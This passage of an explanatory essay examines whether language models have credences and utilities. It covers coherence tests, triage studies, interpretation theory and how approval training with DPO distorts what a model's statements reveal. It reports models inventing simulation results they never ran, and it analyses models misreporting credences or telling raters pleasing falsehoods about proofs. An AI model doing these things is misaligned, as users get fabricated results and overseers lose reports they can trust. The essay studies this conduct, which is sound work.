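A model's credences can also conflict with each other. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.6 to a proof being correct and 0.5 to its being incorrect. Exactly one of these claims must be true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. The standard argument against such credences uses bets. Suppose the model will pay up to its credence, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. It buys a ticket on "correct" for $0.60 and one on "incorrect" for $0.50. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the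 model spends $1.10, gets $1 back and loses $0.10 whether or not the proof is correct. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on forecasting questions, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on a review site. They checked three requirements:

- **Normalisation.** Credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should add up to 1.
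- **Monotonicity.** A claim can't be more probable than something it implies. A score of at least 95% can't be more probable than one of at least 90%.
- **Extensionality.** Two descriptions of the same event should get the same credence.

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, the models broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the researchers asked the questions in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model.

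Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps separate conversations consistent. The results within one conversation are weaker evidence of stable credences than they look, because a model whose context includes its answer of 0.6 for one possibility can get 0.4 for the other by subtraction. The results across conversations may overstate the inconsistency, because answers of 0.30 and 0.31 to equivalent questions violate extensionality just as answers of 0.3 and 0.8 do.

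A rational agent must also update its credences correctly on new evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the exact rules linking each family to experimental results, and asked for probabilities as results came in. The models' answers soon drifted far from the correct probabilities when they didn't use reasoning, but recent models with reasoning came close to them in the simpler version of the task.

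Reasoning can also lead copies of the same model to different beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had each of two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So it is sometimes useful to ascribe a credence to a single conversation rather than to the network.

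### Whether coherence norms apply

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. If language models are also arational, a Dutch book against one shows that we were wrong to treat its numbers as credences, not that its thinking is faulty.

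The argument that some models are arational starts from what makes a state a belief:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Imagining is different: someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it has.
2. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the job of helping it predict that text.
3. A false picture of the world can do this job better than a true one, for instance if it is simpler and fits what people write.
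4. Falsehood alone therefore doesn't make such a state defective, so the state isn't a belief, even if it represents the world.

Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help make answers truthful. Truth can then become part of those states' function, and the states can become beliefs. On this view, coherence norms may apply to a finished chatbot but not to the text predictor it started as.

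This argument depends on what the raters could check, as does the proposal that human trainers pass on a standard aimed at truth. An interpretationist can also reject its first step, because she doesn't think it matters what training selected a state for. She would still care about coherence, because attributing wildly incoherent credences to a model does very little to predict its behaviour.

### Do decisions match stated probabilities?

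*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a credence inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models stated less informative probabilities. They also often had a higher credence threshold for acting when the same decision was framed as a bet.

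A model's decisions could reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives many patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease and diagnoses only some of them. If 0.3 reflects all the information the model used, the patients it diagnoses shouldn't be ill more often than the others. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and four medical problems. The test doesn't require any assumption about how much weight a model gives each kind of mistake.

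All 16 combinations failed, though most of the failures were small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by about 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices shifted consistently towards one diagnosis as the stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly failed this test.

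A model could pass both tests and still misreport its beliefs. Suppose a model always states half its real credence. Doubling the stated number gives the real credence, so no information is lost, and the model's choices still shift in the right direction as the stated number changes. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

### Solving for beliefs and utilities together

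As in the earlier example of treating a possible infection, researchers can infer a model's utilities by combining its stated probabilities with its decisions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this for emergency triage, where the model decides whether to send a patient to hospital straight away:

1. In one conversation, they described a patient and asked how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
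2. In another conversation, they gave the same description and asked for a recommendation.
3. They repeated this for 1,248 case descriptions and estimated the probability above which the model tended to recommend emergency care.
4. They converted this threshold into a cost ratio.

If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring a patient is an emergency probability of 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). A model that refers patients when this probability is above about 1 in 11 acts as if missing an emergency were ten times as bad as referring unnecessarily. If it refers them only above about 10 in 11, it acts as if an unnecessary referral were ten times as bad. Only the ratio matters, because making both errors twice as bad would leave every decision unchanged.

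The study started from an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. The service had identified only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and the other models they tested were very good at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient who needed emergency care and one who didn't, the models assigned the first a higher probability of needing it at least 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini in a prompt that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half.

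Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from the priorities built into the decisions, not from a lack of medical knowledge. Priorities can't be the whole explanation, because changing them alone should catch more emergencies but also cause more unnecessary referrals, and here unnecessary referrals didn't increase. The original decisions must also have made poor use of the information in the model's own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues note that the product caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities would allow, and suggest that it may not have weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals in any consistent way.

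With no priorities in the prompt, the inferred ratios ranged from moderately to strongly favouring safety across the models tested, including GPT-5-mini. The product may have behaved differently because of its unpublished instructions, or because GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities were too low. A model that refers patients when its stated probability of an emergency is above 0.2 seems to favour safety, but it will still miss many emergencies if it rates their probability at 0.1. Most of the models did give poorly calibrated probabilities.

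Asking a model about its priorities is a poor substitute for inferring them from its behaviour. Yamin and colleagues compared the two methods in the earlier diagnosis study, which inferred how models weigh different errors. Priorities inferred from behaviour matched 61–82% of the models' decisions, while those the models reported matched only 24–60%. The models tended to exaggerate how much more importance they gave to avoiding missed illnesses than to avoiding false alarms.

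Beliefs and utilities were also hard to separate by changing the prompt. Adding a probability to the prompt should affect only a model's beliefs, but it also changed the inferred utilities, because the models became less willing to put off a diagnosis.

All of these estimates depend on the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues added random errors of about 10% to them, and the typical inferred cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. Systematic misreporting would distort the estimates more. Suppose a model thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, so it acts when its credence is above 0.2, but it always states half its credence. It will seem to act above 0.1, and we will infer that it thinks a missed illness is nine times as bad. More cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

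### Does the answer depend on how you ask?

One objection to all this work is that a stated belief may be a product of the question. The blogger Jessica, in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, makes fun of a broader objection, that language models don't have beliefs. A speaker trying to present research on models' beliefs switches to "subjective distributions" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors", but the audience objects to each new term. The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them, often violate the axioms of probability and don't always explain people's decisions.

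Research on people supports this reply. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* cites reviews stressing that asking for a belief may shape it, so researchers often judge a method by how well the reported beliefs predict actions. Asking can also change what people do next, but with a model, researchers can avoid this by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. However, economists often pay people for accurate reports, assuming that people want money, and there is no equally safe assumption about what a model wants.

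Models, like people, could have beliefs even if their answers depend somewhat on the question, but those beliefs may be less stable than people's. Yamin and colleagues tested the stability of models' answers to their medical questions by telling the models that they would be scored on the accuracy of their probabilities. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama's answers changed considerably more, so its stated probabilities deserve less trust.

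### Error, confabulation, role play and lying

A false statement can come from quite different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a chatbot says that Balzac married in Paris.

| Kind of false statement | What the chatbot believes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Error | He married in Paris | To inform the user |
| Confabulation | Nothing definite about where he married | To give a plausible answer, without aiming to mislead |
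| Role play | He married in Berdychiv | To say what a character would say, without aiming to convince the user |
| Lie | He married in Berdychiv | The user to believe that it was Paris |

We can't call a statement a lie without ascribing a belief to the speaker. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that MASK, a test of lying in language models, assumes researchers can find out what a model believes. A correct answer to a neutral question isn't enough to show this, because the model could give it without having a stable belief. If the model names many different towns when asked the same question in new conversations, it is more likely to be confabulating than lying. But always answering Paris doesn't rule out confabulation, since one made-up answer may just be much more plausible than the others.

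A lie also requires a desire about the listener. If Frankish is right that chatbots want only to play the chat game, they can't lie, and a false answer is at most a bad move in the game.

A chatbot that believes "Paris" is the wrong answer, but says it to win the approval of a rater who believes it is right, is hard to classify using the table. The chatbot may not care what the rater believes as long as she approves. If so, its answer isn't a lie by the table's definition, but it is by a looser one that requires only asserting what one believes to be false. If the rater had no opinion and would approve only if the answer convinced her, the chatbot would want her to believe it as a means to approval, and saying "Paris" would be a lie by both definitions.

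In a more difficult version of the protein task, Filbry and colleagues found that the models recognised that they needed to run a simulation but had no means of running one. The models carried on as if they did and reported made-up results. This behaviour is hard to classify. The models may have mistakenly believed that they had run the simulation, written plausible numbers without any belief about where the numbers came from, produced the kind of report a scientist would write, or wanted the reader to think that the simulation had taken place. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to a Python interpreter, it wrote and ran a real simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. It was therefore willing to do the work when it could, but we can't infer from this what it believed when it made up the results.

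## Why the same behaviour fits many goals and beliefs

The made-up simulation results were hard to interpret partly because we know so little about what else the models would have done. But even if we knew everything an agent would ever do, several sets of beliefs and goals could explain its behaviour equally well. This problem affects people, chess computers and language models, and it doesn't depend on approval training.

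### Trading belief against desire

Suppose the woman with the umbrella leaves it at home. Her utility is again 10 for staying dry with free hands and 0 for getting wet, but this time we don't know her utility *x* for staying dry while carrying the umbrella. If her credence in rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − *p*), and taking it has an expected utility of *x*. Leaving it makes sense if *x* is at most 10 × (1 − *p*), and we can find such an *x* for any credence. If *p* is 0.2, *x* can be as high as 8, so she may find umbrellas only a slight nuisance. If *p* is 0.9, *x* can be at most 1, so she must find carrying one almost as bad as getting soaked.

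Two explanations of the same act can involve opposite desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand than hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

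In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that this flexibility makes Lewis's principles of charity and rationalisation trivial. Piper argues that anything Karl does would confirm them, because we can always ascribe to him some unknown desire that his behaviour efficiently satisfies. The principles would then let us redescribe his behaviour without helping us understand it. Piper also thinks that charity, by treating Karl as basically like us, hides the differences in motivation that made him hard to understand.

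The first objection is right about single acts. Over many acts, the rationalisation principle rules some things out if we keep the agent's desires fixed. Someone who always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea can satisfy it only by being indifferent between all three. But we could still explain her choices by describing the outcomes in more detail, for example by saying that she likes tea except when juice is the alternative. So the principle rules anything out only if we also limit what an agent can care about. Lewis did set such limits. Elliott quotes a later paper in which Lewis says that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

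### Planners and rewards

Alice is rational on both explanations of her call. If we also don't know how rational an agent is, the possibilities multiply. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a combination of two parts. Its reward function, *R*, represents what it wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Its planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and so includes all its skills, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

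*p*(*R*) = π

The observer in their argument already knows the whole policy and has to work back to the planner and the reward. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. Suppose an agent can travel by train or plane and always takes the train. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for the train | Reward for the plane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
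| Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Train |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Train |
| Indifferent: takes the train whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Train |

Suppose an agent takes the train instead of the plane. It may be rational and like the train. It may be anti-rational, disliking the train but always doing the opposite of what would satisfy its desires. Or it may be indifferent, with a fixed habit that ignores reward, so that it would take the train even if the reward were 1 for the plane and −1 for the train. More generally, for any reward function and any policy, there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that produces that policy from that reward function. Observing the agent therefore can't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

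Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. Some others disappear once we watch a rational agent in enough different environments. More observation can't remove this one, because the policy already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

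The ambiguity matters to anyone trying to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, according to which any policy the helper adopts could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Suppose the helper is booking the agent's next trip and doesn't know which of two options is worth 1 to the agent and which is worth −1. Choosing the wrong option loses 2 compared with choosing the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss.

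*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, but the choice doesn't matter in practice because their predictions are the same. The choice between sets of preferences does matter, because an AI system built to satisfy one set might act very differently from one built to satisfy another. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. She may want the coffee, or she may want to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. An AI system could also conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since those who try it behave as if they want more.

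### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An obvious reply is that the anti-rational and indifferent agents are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
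2. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines are enough to specify each pair in the table. For the rational pair, they set the reward at 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes very little code. So for any pair that fits, a pair with the opposite desires fits too and is about as simple.
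4. A sensible account of a human being is probably more complex than the pairs in the table. It has to specify which acts are mistakes and how serious they are, and the policy doesn't contain this information.

The first three steps assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, but that would build the answer into the language. The fourth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these buyers would have to say how much of each price reflected desire rather than the irrelevant number, and why the number's effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is rational also vary between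 cultures and between people.

The fourth step may fail for simpler agents. The shortest description of a chess computer's moves may well be that it searches for a way to win. But the third step provides an equally good alternative, a computer whose goal is to lose and which always picks the move it rates worst for that goal. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann argue that similar pairs of planner and reward do well even if we penalise slow programs or require the two to be about equally complex.

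Information about an agent's internal workings might help. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Reading Alice's program would show which of the two describes her, but only if we know what its variables stand for. The variables in a neural network are not labelled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

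Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. One example, the rationalisation principle, excludes the anti-rational and indifferent agents because neither has a good reason to take the train. But it doesn't exclude a rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, including its mistakes.

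### The trilemma

Assuming that an agent is rational still may not tell us what it believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any existing decision theory fails the interpreter in at least one of three ways. It may allow several incompatible interpretations, it may not apply to ordinary agents, or it may require information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts. They work through four theories:

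| Theory | What the interpreter has to know | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's | The agent's preferences between pieces of news | Several incompatible sets of credences fit |
| Savage's | Its preferences between acts, including impossible ones | Ordinary agents don't have all these preferences |
| James Joyce's | Its preferences, and which of any two claims it thinks more likely | Its preferences don't reveal which claim it thinks more likely |
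| Richard Bradley's | Its preferences between conditional statements as well | Many of these preferences would never show up in a choice |

The example of the mathematician waiting to hear from a journal illustrated the problem with Jeffrey's theory. We could use the theory to work out which outcome she thinks more likely if, for everything she could want, there were something she wanted more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that.

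Bradley's theory avoids the problem by adding preferences between conditionals, such as preferring to learn "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" rather than "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not a choice of which conditional is true.

We can ask a language model which conditional it would rather learn is true, or which of two claims it thinks is more likely. Lewis's interpreter can't ask Karl these questions because she doesn't yet understand his language. The third problem is therefore less serious for language models, provided we trust their answers. But trusting their answers requires an assumption about what the model wants, which is part of what we are trying to infer.

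The trilemma is less of a problem for Lewis because, as Elliott points out, he didn't rely on preferences alone. Elliott also distinguishes Jeffrey's theory from the theorem that Bolker proved for it. The theorem assumes more than the theory does, so an agent can fit the theory without satisfying all the theorem's axioms.

Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences from choices. He imagines Karl cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. Karl's first choice is to change lanes, his second is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his third is to stop. To observe his preference between the last two, we would have to take away the option of changing lanes. But if we did that by parking a van in the other lane, we would also change his beliefs. He would realise that the other cyclist couldn't go round him either, and he would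 stop. Deleting an option from a model's prompt can likewise change the model's beliefs, because the prompt is also its evidence about its situation.

### Beliefs about what lies out of reach

Some alternative interpretations are much stranger. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops an argument that Lewis had sketched. Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so that he can catch them. Normally we would say that he wants to be rich in a world like ours and believes he lives in one. On a deviant interpretation of the same action, he believes he lives in a "bubble" world, where things behave normally only in his immediate surroundings, and he wants to be rich in such a world.

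Suppose that, on the ordinary interpretation, Karl has a credence of 0.99 that the world is normal and 0.01 that it is a bubble world. His utility in a normal world is 10 if he is rich and 1 if he is poor, and in a bubble world it is 0 either way. If hitting the seesaw is sure to make him rich and doing nothing leaves him poor, hitting it has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, and doing nothing has one of 0.99. The bubble interpretation swaps the credences and utilities of the two worlds. The expected utilities stay the same, so it explains his action equally well.

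Williams shows that this works for everything Karl might do, not just for hitting the seesaw. We sort the possible worlds into groups, so that no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could take would distinguish two worlds in the same group. If two interpretations agree on the total credence and average utility of each group, the same actions are rational under both, whatever evidence Karl receives. So we can redistribute the credence within a group as we like, provided the group's average utility stays the same.

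The original argument works with Jeffrey's decision theory but fails with the one Lewis endorsed, though Williams offers ways to extend it. The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. It has to include distant stars if Karl directly sees them, but it can be tiny if he directly perceives only his own sensations.

For a chatbot without tools, the bubble could be as small as the text of the conversation. A chatbot that believes it is advising a real patient and wants her to recover may write the same words as one that believes the patient is fictional and wants the fictional patient to recover. We could test for this difference by giving the chatbot a tool that could check whether the patient exists, but there would still be other possibilities that the tool couldn't check.

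### Whether evidence fixes what to believe

The principle of charity, which is to ascribe the beliefs that are reasonable given the agent's evidence, should narrow the options. How much it helps depends on whether the same evidence can make more than one belief reasonable. Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, argue that interpreters have a problem whether or not it can. They are arguing against the view that the correct interpretation is the one that makes an agent as rational as possible, given its evidence and its dispositions to act.

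Suppose first that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one belief. Two possible versions of a man named Karl have each found a few green emeralds in a quarry. One concludes that the next emerald will be green, while the other is more cautious and thinks it might be blue. Both like green and blue emeralds, and both go looking for the next one. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two could share all their evidence and all their dispositions to act. If so, nothing the interpreter is allowed to use would show that their beliefs differ.

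If instead each body of evidence makes exactly one set of beliefs rational, the interpreter ascribes those beliefs to Karl and then chooses desires that make sense of his actions. She can always find some, except perhaps where pain, morality or a few bizarre desires are involved. Karl then comes out almost perfectly rational, which is absurd, because people are often irrational.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Buchanan and Dogramaci let the interpreter consider what Karl would do if he saw an ice cream, but not what he would do if he had different beliefs about the value of emeralds. But Karl could also see a dealer's sign offering money for green emeralds, which would change those beliefs. The confident Karl should then be willing to pay more than the less confident Karl for the right to dig up the next emerald. If the two Karls behaved identically after every possible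 message, it would be much less clear that one was more confident than the other. We could run this test on copies of a language model.

The second half doesn't affect Lewis's own theory, which, as Elliott stresses, requires only imperfect rationality. But an interpreter who allows for mistakes has to know roughly how many and what kind to expect.

### Looking for the missing constraints

Lewis expected some interpretations to remain indeterminate. When no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations of a person's attitudes could both fit the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

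He presented this as a credo rather than an argument, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to hope that a better decision theory will turn up. But Lewis did propose further constraints, and Elliott divides the resulting theory into two parts. Principles of fit connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour. When several interpretations fit equally well, principles of humanity favour the one with the beliefs and desires we would find reasonable in someone who had lived that person's life. They count against the bubble interpretation because a normal life gives nobody a reason to hold the beliefs it attributes to them.

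To show how the constraints work together, Elliott describes an "option-fatalist", who believes that whatever she does is the only thing she can do. The rationalisation principle can't rule out interpreting someone this way, because an act with no alternatives is trivially the best one available. But ordinary experience gives people plenty of reason to think they have options, so an option-fatalist's beliefs don't fit the evidence a person normally has.

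Lewis later advised interpreting Karl's kind before Karl himself. This further constraint could exclude an interpretation that explains Karl's actions well but would fail to make sense of everyone else's.

### Which assumptions carry over to language models

Lewis could be confident that a constraint was missing because he assumed that almost every human has beliefs and desires. We can't assume this about a language model, so if two interpretations fit everything a model would do, there may be no missing constraint to find.

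Assumptions about how an agent learns from evidence probably carry over best from people to models. A model trained on human writing has learned many of the generalisations that people make, so we can expect it to predict another green emerald after seeing several. But its circumstances differ from ours. Researchers often place models in fictional situations, so a model may have good reason to believe that its patient doesn't exist, even though that belief would be bizarre in a person.

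We know much less about what mistakes to expect from a language model than from a person. We know from experience that people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge how long a task will take. A model can make stranger mistakes, such as solving a difficult problem and then choosing an option because of its label. We could study a model's typical mistakes by giving it a known goal, such as winning a game, and recording where it falls short. We would learn about its planner this way if it adopts the goal and would make similar mistakes when pursuing its own goals.

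Comparing a model with others of its kind may help less than it does with people. Lewis could interpret a defective calculator by looking at normal ones of the same type. But copies of a language model have identical weights, so if training has produced an odd goal, every copy has it. Models from other companies are more independent, but their internal states may play different roles. Lewis conceded in a footnote that if human beings turned out to be very different from one another inside, Karl, the person being interpreted, might belong to a kind that contains only himself and versions of him in other possible circumstances. Comparing him with others of his kind would then make little difference.

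Assumptions about basic desires are the hardest to transfer from people to language models. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that we learn to read other people partly by simulating them, which works because their minds resemble ours. If we ask what we would want in Karl's place, the answer will usually include food, safety and company. We may learn little about a chatbot by imagining ourselves in its place. We also can't dismiss a model's supposed desire to produce numbered lists on the grounds that no sane person would have it, as we could a person's supposed craving for a saucer of mud. To judge whether the model's desire is plausible, we need to know which outputs its training reinforced.

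## How training for rater approval undermines the inference

The mathematics of approval training implies that a fully trained model will behave as if approval were its utility, whatever its internal workings. The same mathematics lets us calculate how much we can still learn about the model's beliefs from its statements.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard formulas. Developers start with pairs of replies to the same prompt, *x*, and a record of which reply a rater preferred. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability that a rater prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ is

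P(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / (exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

The reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), is a number representing how good raters find reply *y* to prompt *x*. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers train the reward model to produce numbers that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If raters prefer "The proof is correct" to "The proof is incorrect" in 88% of comparisons, the first reply's reward will be about 2 higher.

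Developers then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the original. Let π_ref(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the original model gives reply *y*, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the trained model does. Training tries to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))

where both averages are over the trained model's replies. The second average measures how far the trained model has departed from the original. It is zero if they are identical, and λ sets how heavily a departure counts. This penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and discourages it from giving one high-scoring reply every time.

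The model that does best on this measure is

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / λ) / Z(*x*)

where Z(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the quantity being maximised as λ log Z(*x*) minus λ times the distance between the trained model and this formula, using the same measure of distance as before. Training can't change the first term, and the distance is never negative, so the maximum comes when the model matches the formula exactly.

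Suppose a user submits a flawed proof, and the original model calls it correct 30% of the time and incorrect the other 70%. The reward is 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". With λ = 1, the fully trained model says "correct" 76% of the time. This rises to 96% with a weaker penalty (λ = 0.5) and falls to 54% with a stronger one (λ = 2).

### Why the fitted utility is approval

The formula is a case of the rule for noisy choices, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(βU). Here β is 1/λ, and the utility of a reply is its reward plus λ log π_ref(*y* | *x*), a bonus for replies that the original model was already likely to give. An interpreter with access to both models can remove the bonus by taking the log of the ratio of their probabilities for each reply. In the example with λ at 1, she gets log(0.76 ÷ 0.3) = 0.93 and log(0.24 ÷ 0.7) = −1.07. The difference is 2,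 the same as the difference between the rewards.

She can recover rewards this way only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor which model is best. So she can tell how much more raters liked one verdict on a proof than another, but not whether they liked the model's reviews of proofs more than its poems.

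Her result shows what the raters preferred, and would be the same whatever made the model reply as it does. For example, Rafailov and colleagues invented direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, making preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Ideally, it still produces the model in the formula, so the interpreter would recover the same rewards even though no reward model had scored a reply.

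She could also find a reward function for a model trained without raters. If a developer trained a model only on transcripts of honest experts, that model would be optimal for the reward function λ log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)). This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of rewarding an agent for whatever it does. A reward function that fits a model's behaviour well is therefore no evidence that the model represents anyone's approval, let alone wants it.

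Real training stops short of the optimum, and a reward model reproduces its raters' judgments imperfectly, so a utility function would fit a real model's behaviour less closely. But a looser fit is no reason to interpret that function as the model's motive.

### What a statement is still worth

Approval training also weakens the evidence that statements provide about beliefs. Suppose a model reviews a proof, and before reading its verdict we think it equally likely that the model believes the proof is correct and that it doesn't. Raters favour "The proof is correct". The model says this with a probability of 0.95 if it believes it and 0.90 if it doesn't. After it says so, our credence that it believes the proof is correct should be

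0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

If a speaker says it with probability 0.95 when she believes it and 0.05 when she doesn't, the figure is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. We would need about 55 independent statements from the model to learn as much as we learn from one of hers. Asking the same model 55 times wouldn't give us independent statements, because the same bias affects every reply.

The formula for the trained model shows how a fairly honest speaker could become such a poor source. Suppose the original model says "correct" 80% of the time when it believes the proof is correct and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that raters give "correct" a reward 3 higher than "incorrect" in both cases, and that λ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of "correct" by exp(3), or about 20, which raises the two probabilities to 99% and 83%. If we start with a credence of 0.50 that the model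 believes the proof is correct, hearing "correct" would have raised it to 0.80 before training, but raises it only to 0.54 afterwards.

A verdict of "incorrect" has become more informative. It used to give us a credence of 0.80 that the model didn't believe the proof was correct, and now gives us 0.93. Similarly, people's criticism of a friend's work usually tells us more than their praise. An interpreter who knows which verdicts the raters prefer can therefore still learn from a model's unpopular ones, though the model may rarely give them.

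Lewis's manifestation principle makes an exception for speakers with a special reason to deceive. People have such reasons only occasionally, and often with visible causes, such as a debt or a surprise party, so an interpreter can set those occasions aside and learn from the rest. But if a model wants approval from raters who like hearing that proofs are correct, it has a reason to say "correct" whenever anyone submits a proof. The exception then applies to every proof, and an interpreter who sets aside all those occasions has no verdicts left to learn from.

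### Why it matters whether raters can check

The damage depends on raters preferring "correct" regardless of the proof. Suppose instead that they check each proof and give the true verdict a reward 3 higher than the false one. If the same original model has accurate beliefs about proofs, then after training it says "correct" 99% of the time when it believes the proof is correct and 1% of the time when it doesn't, so its statement is better evidence than it was before training. Even a model that wants only approval has to work out whether the proof is correct, because that is the best way to predict which verdict the raters will reward.

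Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe what goes wrong when raters can't check an output. In their model, a rater values an output by estimating the strength of each of its features and weighting each estimate by how much she likes that feature. Her estimates can be wrong because she saw only part of what the system did, or because she saw everything but can't judge a feature. For example, they describe a rater who lacks the skill to tell whether an attempted proof of a conjecture is correct.

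Suppose a rater values a true verdict at 10 and a pleasant one at 2, and she wrongly believes a flawed proof is sound.

| Review of the flawed proof | Value by her own standards | Score she gives |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" (false but pleasant) | 2 | 12 |
| "Incorrect" (true but unpleasant) | 10 | 0 |

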